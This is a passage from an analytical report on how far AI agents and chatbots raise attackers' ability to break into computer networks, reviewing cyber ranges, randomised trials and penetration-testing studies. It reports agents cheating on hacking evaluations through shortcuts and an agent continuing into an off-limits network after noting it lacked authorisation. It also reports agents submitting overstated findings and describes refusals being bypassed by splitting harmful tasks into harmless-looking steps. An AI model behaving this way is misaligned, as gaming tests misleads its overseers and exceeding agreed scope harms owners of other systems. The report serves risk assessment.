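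A bigger gap is that none of the three ranges has properly tested whether a model can get in from outside. Zero Energy would have done so without the configuration mistake, and Thesis9 reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Booz Allen's own test started earlier in the attack. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, a leading model went from initial access to full control of a network without human direction. An operator might also get a foothold another way, such as with a stolen password.

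Choosing a target and using the result of an attack take little technical skill, but a criminal's profit comes from them. The exercises end when the agent has control. An extortionist then has to work out which data the victim would pay for, negotiate, and collect the money without being caught. An agent may help with all of this, but a range score is not evidence that it can.

### An expert's 20 hours

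The difficulty of The Last Ones is given as 20 hours, an estimate of how long a person would take without the agent. The agent completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of A. Nobody measured T, because no expert worked with the agent, so these results don't show that the agent would save an expert 20 hours.

In terms of completion, the uplift is close to zero if the expert would finish the range anyway, given enough time.

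An agent that succeeds alone 30% of the time (A = 0.3) could save an expert many hours, save nothing, or slow the expert down, depending on how it is used. Suppose a job takes 20 hours by hand, and the expert starts the agent, checks its work, and does the whole job by hand if it has failed. If instructing and checking take one hour, the earlier formula, c + (1 − A)t, gives an expected time of 1 + 0.7 × 20, or 15 hours, a saving of five. If they take six hours, the expected time is 20 hours and the agent saves nothing. The saving could be much larger if the expert can pick up where a failed run stopped, because the agent gets through more than half of the steps even when it fails. On a monitored network the saving could be negative, since the agent's mistakes might expose the expert.

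Likewise, a time horizon of 16 minutes with 80% reliability doesn't mean that an expert saves 16 minutes, or 80% of 16 minutes, on each task.

### How much danger the scores show

An autonomous score is much more informative in the case of people who could not have done the job themselves, because an agent that finishes alone needs no skilled partner. A novice's H on Zero Energy is presumably close to zero. We can therefore conclude, without a trial with participants, that the minimum uplift from delegation, A − H, is close to 100 percentage points for a novice who can supply everything in the table and obtain the model without its safeguards.

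Similarly, one of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is by being able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and UK AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating. The NCSC responded to the rapid progress by warning every organisation, not just the most likely targets, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

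Some evidence of danger comes from outside the prepared networks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Nobody had weakened those systems for a test. In most cases, though, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so these incidents are better evidence of how many real systems are easy targets than of what models can do to hard ones.

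The case against relying on the scores is that the test conditions were so permissive. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, UK AISI itself noted that the range had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy later addressed part of this objection, because it had stronger protection and no planted attack route, but it did not address the lack of active defenders.

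Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol 94%. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though Astra solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. UK AISI describes Zero Energy, which Astra solved, as hardened, so the two testers evidently use different standards for that term.

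Defences aimed at AI attackers may also help. In Booz Allen's tests, they cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz. Booz Allen sells such defences, so the figure may be inflated. Even if it is right, attackers could partly compensate by trying more often, because each attempt is cheap. If an agent's success rate fell from 100% to 5%, at $168 per attempt, each successful break-in would still cost only about $3,400 on average, though the 19 failed attempts might alert defenders.

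A second objection is that test flaws are easier to find than real ones. The Next Web reports that nearly every model in Booz Allen's study did well on a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models that tried to find a real, unfamiliar flaw in a large piece of software scored zero. If the figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* are right, the gap is smaller for that model, which scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The drop is large, but a model that scores 39% on recent flaws is still dangerous.

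Agents also sometimes cheat by reaching the goal through a shortcut in the test. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A success of this kind does not show that the agent could reach the same goal on a real network, so testers have to read the records of successful runs before they trust a score.

Few attackers can use these models as UK AISI did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help when OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such safeguards may be one reason why, as of September 2026, Martin reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks.

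Refusals are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the 4-to-7-month lag also holds for the skills that Zero Energy requires, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

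## Trials with novices and technical users, and a retest with agents

In 2024, Meta had 62 of its employees attack practice machines, first without its language model Llama 3 405B and then with it. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, found no significant improvement with the model. RAND later ran a larger and better designed trial with leading chatbots of 2025 and also found little improvement. In 2026, agents solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour, including those that almost none of the participants had finished.

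### Meta's study of Llama 3

Half of Meta's participants were experts in offensive security. Meta called the other 31 participants novices, but it accepted only people familiar with a Linux terminal, so "technical users" would describe them better.

Each participant had an hour to attack one machine with a search engine, then an hour to attack a second with a search engine and the model. An attack had four phases: surveying the machine, finding a possible weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full administrative control. Participants used the model in a chat window and copied text between it and their terminal. Meta gave them an unmoderated version, so refusals should have had little effect. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their times against the terminal records.

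| Group | Phases completed with the model, compared with without | Time per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39 against 32) | 9 min 12 s less | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less | 0.75 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Neither value is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each hour had 124 phases to complete (four for each of the 31 novices), and the share the novices completed rose from 26% to 31%. None of them completed the last phase in either hour, although both machines were easy by the standards of the training site that hosted them.

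Even a significant gain would have been hard to interpret, because every participant worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Meta randomised which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines would not be mistaken for uplift. But people may do better in a second hour because they have practised, or worse because they are tired. If this order effect is o and the uplift is u, the change from the first hour to the second in Meta's design is o + u, and adding participants would not separate the two. If half of the participants had used the model first, their change would have been o − u, and half the difference between the two groups' changes would have been u.

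A weakness of that remedy is that someone who learned a technique from the model in the first hour would still know it in the second. Randomly assigning people to work either with or without the model avoids both problems, but it requires more participants because differences between people then add noise to the comparison.

The order of the two hours could have raised or lowered the measured uplift. Participants began the second hour only five to ten minutes after the first, so they were already warmed up and perhaps had techniques to reuse, which would exaggerate the uplift. But some may have hurried because their session was running late, and one was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the observers might want them complete. Wan and colleagues list all these problems and conclude that they cannot say whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias.

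When asked about the model, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said that it helped them learn faster or more efficiently. But the correlations between such ratings and the time participants actually saved were all below 0.2, so people's impressions of how much AI helps them are evidently a poor substitute for measurement.

Llama 3 also performed poorly at hacking by itself. Wan and colleagues ran 85 tests in which it attacked a Windows machine with known weaknesses. It found open ports and running services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. They used a simple harness and acknowledge that Llama 3 might have achieved more with a better one. So the autonomous score and the uplift were both low in 2024.

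### RAND's randomised trial

UK AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With random assignment, practice and tiredness should have affected both groups about equally, so this design avoids the main flaw in Meta's.

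The trial had three attack chains, one of them easier than the others.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

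The novices' gain in speed was not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the completion estimates as generally not significant either. They see limited evidence of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most.

The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but not the finishers within them. Suppose that, of ten novices without AI, only the two ablest finish, in four hours each. With AI, those two would take two hours each, and three weaker novices would also finish, in six hours each. The average time would rise from 4 hours to 4.4, even though AI helped everybody who finished. The 2.2-fold figure could therefore be too low. It could also be too high if it depends on a few unusually quick people. Meta calculated its p-values with a method that avoids this problem by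 including people who had not finished when time ran out.

Novices gained most on the first questions of the chains, a pattern RAND calls onboarding uplift. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave these novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and they advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help. If much of the gain came from motivation, the effect could be greater outside a trial, where a hobbyist who gets stuck on the first step can stop.

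The chatbots may still have helped later in the chain, despite the onboarding pattern. If AI gets weaker novices through the first step, the AI group will have a larger share of weak members at the second step than the control group. Comparing only the people who reach the second step would then understate how much AI helps there.

### What "not significant" leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no uplift. They may be just as compatible with a large one. How large depends mainly on the number of participants. With n people in each group, the standard error of the estimated uplift is

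√( H(1 − H)/n + T(1 − T)/n )

where H and T are again the success rates without and with AI. Under the usual conventions, a trial counts as able to detect an uplift if it would give a significant result at least 80% of the time, which requires a true uplift of about 2.8 standard errors. This table shows what that means when success rates are near 50%.

| People in each group | 95% margin of error | Smallest uplift detected reliably |
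|---|---|---|
| 39 | ±22 points | 32 points |
| 78 | ±16 points | 22 points |
| 121 | ±13 points | 18 points |
| 1,568 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |

RAND's trial had about 78 people in each of its two groups. With groups that small, it would probably not have detected an increase in the completion rate from 40% to 55% due to AI, even though most governments would want to know about an increase that large.

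Estimates for novices or technical participants alone are even less precise. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the 95% confidence interval around their 18-point gain would run from roughly −4 to 40 points. A trial with groups of that size would fail to detect a true gain of 18 points nearly two-thirds of the time. For technical participants, the interval around their 5-point gain would run from about −17 to 27 points.

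The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker than the evidence for either group's gain. The estimated gains were 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 31 points because it combines the errors of both estimates. Reliably detecting a true difference of 13 points would take more than 1,800 participants. It is plausible on other grounds that AI helps less skilled people more, but this trial adds little support.

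These calculations assume success rates near 50%, where random variation is greatest. If only a few percent of the control group finish, a smaller uplift would be statistically significant.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting an estimate with its interval, which is more useful than reporting whether the result is significant. A policymaker can see from an interval of −4 to 40 points that AI may well help novices a lot and that the trial was too small to settle the matter, whereas "no significant uplift" sounds reassuring.

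The same guidelines set a stricter p-value limit of 0.005 for novel causal claims. That would reduce false alarms, but with 78 people in each group it would raise the smallest uplift the trial could reliably detect from 22 points to 29. The stricter limit makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but missing a real effect may be more harmful for a government that has to decide whether chatbots help criminals.

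### Challenges that almost nobody finishes

More participants would not have helped much on the two harder chains because of what statisticians call a floor effect. When almost everybody fails with or without AI, the completion rate stays near zero in both groups, even if AI greatly improves people's performance.

Suppose that a chain has five independent steps and a novice has a 20% chance of passing each one. If AI doubles that to 40%, the chance of finishing the whole chain rises from 0.03% to 1%, so a group of 78 people with AI would probably contain one finisher or none, about the same as a group without it. If better AI doubles the chance per step again, to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to 33%, or about 26 people out of 78. A trial that counted only completions would show no effect from the first doubling and a huge effect from the second, even though both doubled the chance of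 passing each step.

A result near zero can therefore go out of date suddenly, because it reveals little about how close people are to finishing. Completion rates in the biology trial described earlier were also near zero, even though the AI group made progress on the intermediate steps.

Almost all participants failed RAND's harder chains. If AI in 2025 had enabled even a quarter of them to finish, the trial would have shown it. But even if nobody in a group of 78 finishes, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, which would be many people in a large population of would-be attackers.

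Counting completed steps instead of completed tasks partly avoids the floor effect. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) used eight tasks realistic for an unskilled attacker, divided each into steps, and had 38 novices make 101 attempts. Some had code written by mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

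A second analysis of the same data compared the effects task by task and found no significant effect. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen novice with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues attribute the difference between the two analyses to the small number of tasks, which seems right. Averaging over attempts gives a fairly good estimate for these eight tasks, but eight tasks are a small sample for drawing conclusions about hacking in general.

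They also report that weaker performers gained the most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits the skill-levelling idea, but part of the gain may be a statistical artifact. Some people who score badly once were just unlucky, and they tend to do better next time with or without help. If performers were ranked by their scores without AI, some of the 47% would have appeared even if the code had been worthless.

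A gain of nearly one step is modest, and we can infer little from it about completed attacks. The number of successful attacks could rise a lot if the help is with a step that stops nearly everybody, but it will hardly rise if most novices already pass that step. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies concentrate on the bottlenecks.

### How much refusals reduced the uplift

Half of the RAND participants who had AI got at least one refusal. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, or about one in five of all participants with AI. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

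The trial can't show by how much. Nobody assigned refusals at random, and participants who met the most refusals may have been those who asked the most questions or got far enough to ask about sensitive matters. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't could therefore make refusals look harmless or even helpful. The trial could have measured the effect directly by giving a third group unrestricted versions of the same models.

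Participants had up to eight hours, and a few extra messages can't have taken much of that, so lost time is unlikely to have been the main reason for failure on the harder chains. Refusals could have done more damage by leading novices to abandon the right approach for a worse one, since a novice may not know that the refused approach was right. An expert would more easily find the missing information elsewhere.

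Meta's unmoderated Llama 3 produced no significant uplift either, but that is weak evidence about the effect of refusals because the model was less capable than those in RAND's trial. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused a harmful task when they received it as a series of harmless-looking steps, even when the same models identified the danger in a separate test. The tasks in that study were already divided into steps that experts had validated. Novices would have to find a suitable division themselves, either by planning it or by happening to ask small questions as they worked.

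RAND's trial estimated what an ordinary customer can do with the public product, while Meta's came closer to estimating what an attacker could do without safeguards, so their results would not have been directly comparable even if the tasks and models had been the same.

### The same challenges with agents

In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues retried RAND's challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write code. They used two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

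| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and some older ones | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Use of AI | Chatbot assistance | Delegation |
| Person at the keyboard | Novices and technical users | RAND researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours on the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |
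| Measures | H and T | A, with a little human help |

The trial tested older models in a chat window, while the retest used newer models as agents. The older models might have done much better as agents, and the newer ones might have raised completion rates even in a chat window. Running the trial's 2025 models in Claude Code or a similar harness would separate the two causes, and it would be cheap because it needs no participants.

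Other evidence suggests that both changes mattered. UK AISI's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, was only 16 minutes, so an agent of that year would probably have been unreliable on long chains of steps. The medical trial described earlier also showed how much of a model's ability can be lost when it assists people as a chatbot.

Better models could also change the result of a chatbot trial, even if participants delegate no work to them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations from the biology trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The reanalysis measured the quality of advice, not whether novices would have followed it successfully, but it suggests that the disappointing result was partly due to the models used. The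 result therefore doesn't establish a lasting limit on what novices can do with a chatbot.

RAND's trial was also out of date when it was published. It ended in January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May, when its newest models were about nine months old. The retest followed four weeks later. Anyone who read only the first report could have concluded that AI gave novices little help with hacking, even though publicly available agents could already solve every challenge in the trial.

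In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. They point out that real attackers' agents could do the same with systems that somebody has already broken into and the owner has only partly repaired. But because at least one run did not start from a clean target, its time and cost are probably too low. The retest cost under $20 in total, so even several times that amount would be trivial.

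### Whether a novice could do the same

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that users without hacking expertise can now solve all of these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. They did not recruit new novices to test this. Researchers who knew the challenges started the agent, wrote the instructions and dealt with the interruptions.

The retest therefore measures A, but T has to be inferred. Let q be the share of novices who can install the agent, describe the task, keep it running and recognise when it has finished, as the researchers did. If the agent always succeeds for those people and never for the rest, T = q. Nearly everyone in the trial failed the harder chains without AI, so H is close to zero and the uplift is approximately q.

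RAND's general conclusion would hold unless q were very low. If only a third of novices could manage the operator's part, the uplift on the harder chains would still be about 33 points, well above anything the trial found. The uplift would be under 10 points only if more than nine in ten novices failed at that part. RAND acknowledges that some people without technical skills would find installation daunting, but a chatbot can help them.

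There are two reasons to think q might be lower than it looks. The first is that the researchers were experts imitating novices. Their instructions included no hacking knowledge, but they knew what a complete and relevant description of the task would contain, which a real novice might not know. Similarly, in the medical trial, simulated patients got better results from the chatbots than real people did.

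The second is the hung processes. Sometimes a program that the agent had started stopped responding, and a person had to step in. RAND calls this oversight minimal, but a novice who doesn't know roughly how long a network scan should take might wait for hours on one that has hung, or stop one that is working. The agent needed less than one hour per challenge, so a novice with the trial's eight hours would have time for several such mistakes, and restarting the agent might often be enough. The interruptions would probably delay most novices and cause a few to fail the challenge.

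Two reports from outside RAND differ on whether agents help less skilled people. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a competition in which agentic AI was associated with better results for experienced teams but worse results for less skilled ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an unskilled attacker broke into 14 companies by leaving most of the work to agents. Neither is a randomised comparison, but the second describes an unskilled person doing roughly what RAND inferred such people could do.

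A direct test could be small. If 2% of novices could finish a harder chain without AI and 50% could with an agent, a trial with 15 people in each group would find a significant difference about 85% of the time. Confirming the 18-point gain from chatbots would take many more people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) examined how an agentic hacking framework affects a beginner's entry into CTFs, but it is a case study of learning, which is better suited to finding out where beginners get stuck than to estimating how many would succeed.

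RAND also concludes that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems (those missing available security updates) "very soon, if not now". This goes beyond what the retest showed, because someone attacking a real system has to find it first and may face defenders, and the AI may refuse to help more often than in an obvious exercise. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, since simulated networks without them may soon be too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that UK AISI's hardest range was beaten less than six months later.

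The baseline also differs outside the trial. Unskilled attackers ("script kiddies") have long used attack programs written by more skilled people. Where a ready-made program exists for a known flaw, H is already well above zero, and an agent adds less than it did on RAND's harder chains. The uplift should be greatest for known flaws that have no such program, because a novice who once had to find someone to write one can now ask an agent. It would also be large for attacks that require several programs in sequence, since a novice who has the right programs may still not know how to get from one step to the next.

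## Penetration testers with and without AI

A penetration test is harder to score than a CTF, because no flag marks the end. The tester has to decide which weaknesses to pursue, how far to follow them and when the evidence is good enough to report. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 people with penetration testing experience eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, half of them with an AI agent. Of the 20 with the agent, 13 broke into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The agent failed to break in when it worked alone. In Meta's test two years earlier, experts had gained no measurable benefit from using a chatbot.

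### How testers say they use AI

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people who had done penetration tests, with a median of three years' experience. Of these, 159 had used AI tools for this work in the past year. Among those users, 54% mainly used general programming agents such as Claude Code, and 9% mainly used a chat window. The chatbot trials by Meta and RAND therefore tested a way of working that few of these testers still prefer.

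Sixty of the users mainly give the agent a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps, but 46 of them still have to intervene. About three quarters of all users do substantial checks on AI output before they build on it.

When asked to suppose that AI could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents said a person should still be involved. The most common reason, given by 66% of them, was to control risk and keep the test within agreed limits. This reason would matter less to criminal attackers, who have no client to protect.

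The respondents were volunteers, nearly all in mainland China, and people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how common these tools are among testers elsewhere, and even weaker evidence of how common they are among criminals.

### The experiment

Yu and colleagues matched participants in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair the AI. The network had an outer zone that anyone outside could reach and three internal networks behind a firewall. Participants started with a single address and a statement of what they had permission to test.

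The testers with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could not use any other AI, and the other group could not use any language model. Experts checked every reported weakness against the records of the test and scored the valid ones by severity, from 1 point for information with no demonstrated harm to 8 points for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran Claude Code with the same model once without a person.

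| | People without AI | Agent alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 |
| Highest score | 158 | – | 135 |
| Mean valid findings | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Mean high or critical findings | 4.1 | – | 9.4 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 3 | 0 | 13 |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. High and critical findings account for 78% of the difference in mean score, although minor findings rose by a larger factor than serious ones.

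Of the testers with AI, 65% reached the internal networks, compared with 15% of those without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24 to 76 points. Even the low end would be a large effect, well above RAND's estimate for novices with chatbots. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap between their results is due to agents, newer models or more skilled users.

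AI also raised the average number of machines on which people found weaknesses from 2.55 to 5.70. Almost all of the increase came from a larger share of people getting inside. Once in, people in both groups found weaknesses on about eight machines. But the three people who got in without AI were probably among the most skilled in their group, while the 13 who got in with it were more mixed, so AI may still help after the break-in.

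The highest individual score, 158 points, came from a tester without AI. This is only weak evidence that the strongest testers have the least to gain from AI, because nobody knows what that person would have scored with the agent, and the best of 20 scores depends heavily on who happened to be in which group.

### Experience and time

Yu and colleagues sorted participants into four levels of experience but did not report results for each level. Each group had three people with extensive real-world experience, ten with sustained independent experience, six with established hands-on experience and one with some practical experience.

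The pairs still suggest that the benefit was not confined to less experienced testers. If each pair came from a single level, as the equal numbers suggest, then 13 pairs came from the upper two levels. AI users lost in only two pairs overall, so they won at least 11 of those 13. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time. The data reveal almost nothing about the top level alone, because it had only three pairs and AI users might have lost two of them.

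The study also didn't measure how long each finding took. Everyone had eight hours, so people with AI produced about 1.9 valid findings an hour and people without it about 0.7. Those rates don't show how many hours AI saved, because some of the 17 people who never got inside might have managed it with another day, and others might never have.

### Breadth without depth

People with AI scored on average 39 points higher than people without it, but 10 points lower than the agent alone. The share of people who reached the internal networks was 50 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the agent failed to reach them in its only run. Whether people and AI did better together than apart in this experiment therefore depends on which result is used.

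The two measures disagree because a score adds up findings wherever they are. All 22 of the agent's findings were in the outer zone, where it kept investigating one web application that had many weaknesses but gave it no way further in. Those findings would be useful to someone who wants a list of things to repair, but an extortionist who wants the company's internal files would rather have one weakness that leads inside.

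The study's weakest point is that its claim that the agent needed a person to get inside rests on a single run. An agent that could get in by itself 65% of the time would still fail a single run 35% of the time. Model fees for the group with AI were only about 5% of participants' pay, so ten or twenty more runs would have been cheap and would have settled whether the agent needed a person.

The session records give the claim some independent support. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 went through the same finance application. One of them saw the agent stall on the application that had also taken up the lone agent's time, and told it to go back to the finance application. The agent then got into the internal networks.

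### What people contributed

All 20 participants who had AI began by handing it the whole task. They then intervened between 8 and 182 times each. The median was 44, or about once every 11 minutes.

The agent did most of the technical work, and people mainly directed it. In almost half of the 1,131 interventions, people told the agent what to do next, such as which target to try. In another 22% they restricted or stopped it, and in fewer than 4% they corrected an error. People intervened most often once the agent had a foothold and had to decide where to go next. The agent changed or widened its line of attack after about a third of the interventions and carried on as before after the rest.

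The participants' persistence also mattered. In one session, the agent reported that it had tried every possible route, but the participant told it to look more widely, and it then broke into internal machines. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

People who intervened more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Part of the reason may be that an attack that is going well produces more decisions. Of two participants who used similar amounts of computation, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But a third participant scored 126 with only 27 interventions and about three times as much computation, so frequent guidance wasn't essential to a high score.

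Working with the same agent seems to have made people's attacks more alike. Two of the three people who got inside without AI did so through the network's gateway. Nobody with AI got in that way, and only one had the agent try it. The group without AI made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them rated high or critical. The group with AI made 58 that nobody without it made. Since the full list has 128 findings, the agent working alone must have made eight that no participant did. People and agents evidently overlook different things, so even experts could gain from working with an agent.

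### False reports and work outside the agreed limits

The experts rejected 25.5% of the 411 candidate findings from participants with AI. They rejected about 19% of the 139 from participants without AI, a rate calculated from the figures for accepted findings. The difference in rates is small enough to be chance, but the difference in the number of rejected findings is too large for that, with about 105 from the group with AI and 27 from the group without.

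Some of the rejected claims were false, but others repeated a valid finding in another form or overstated what the tester had achieved. One report, for example, described a suspected weakness in a password system as an account takeover. A client has to pay someone to check such a report, whereas an attacker, who writes no report, loses only the time spent following up a false lead.

AI users also strayed outside the agreed limits much more often. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The AI users took 505 out-of-bounds actions in total, while the other group took 8. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. In one session, the agent proposed testing a network that was off limits, and the participant picked that option from a list. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after noting that the original authorisation didn't include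 the network.

This is a serious fault for a penetration tester, because the machines may belong to somebody else. Criminals work without permission anyway, so they would not need to spend effort keeping the agent within authorized limits. But they would have reason to avoid setting off alarms, and an agent that probes every machine it comes across is easier to notice. Yu and colleagues did not score stealth, so the experiment can't show which of these effects matters more.

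### Whether a stronger agent would change the result

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash in September as the smallest model of a new family. It scored 88.1 on CyberGym, which tests skill with known software flaws. That was higher than any rival in DeepSeek's own table, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. On the small independent benchmark in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), it solved 21 of 100 exercises alone, one fewer than the leader.

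V4.1-Flash may be weak at long attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks the model's predecessor, V4-Pro, matched a leading model released five months earlier. But on The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. If V4.1-Flash has a similar profile, that would explain why it made 22 findings but got no further than the outer zone.

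A stronger model would probably have got past the outer zone of this network alone, at least some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over Zero Energy in every run.

People without AI got inside 15% of the time, so such a model could raise uplift from 50 percentage points to as much as 85. But if the agent alone got inside in 90% of its runs, a person could add at most 10 points. Testers should therefore still do better with AI than without it even after the agent no longer needs them.

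A better harness might have a similar effect, even with the same model. Claude Code is built for programmers, who expect it to stop and ask. Some of what participants contributed, such as telling the agent to keep looking, is easy to automate.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a harness that does this. When the model signals that it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work so far and starts a new session. It also runs several agents in parallel and tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

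Lin and colleagues tested it on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professional penetration testers also took part, each paid $2,000 for about ten hours of work. Findings were scored with the severity points that Yu and colleagues later used, plus points for technical difficulty.

| | Score | Valid submissions | Model fees per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | – |
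| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 | – |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models outscored nine of the ten professionals. It cost about the same per hour as a human tester, $60 by Lin and colleagues' figure. The much cheaper version came seventh and outscored five professionals. The harness matters a lot, since GPT-5 ranged from the middle of the table to the bottom across three results. Some of that gap comes from stopping early, as Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours.

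No professional worked with an agent, so the results don't measure how much an expert gains from working with one, only the minimum they would gain by handing the test to it. Nine of the ten professionals could have beaten their own score by submitting the better agent's findings, if they could run it as well as it ran in the study. The minimum is zero for the best professional, who outscored both agents. These minimums are uncertain because each configuration ran only once.

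The individual findings suggest that a professional and an agent together could have done better than either alone. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old management server that every professional missed, and whose web page modern browsers refuse to open. One professional noted a weak directory server early on but never went back to it, while ARTEMIS would have sent a second agent to investigate at once.

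Lin and colleagues also gave the cheaper version hints about four weaknesses that it had missed but people had found. It then found each at least once, mostly when the hints were fairly specific. They conclude that it struggled more to recognise what to look for than to carry out the attack. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' study, in which participants mostly chose directions and left the execution to the agent. A human colleague would probably help less than these hints did, because the people who wrote them already knew the answers.

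Like the lone agent in the later experiment, ARTEMIS had trouble with depth. The best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. On the remote-control tool, for example, it reported two lesser faults and missed the one that gave control of a machine. It was also wrong more often, with 15 of its 22 submissions across both versions valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71.

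The models dated from 2025, so these limits may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The comparison also didn't include a realistic defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

### How far the participants stand for skilled attackers

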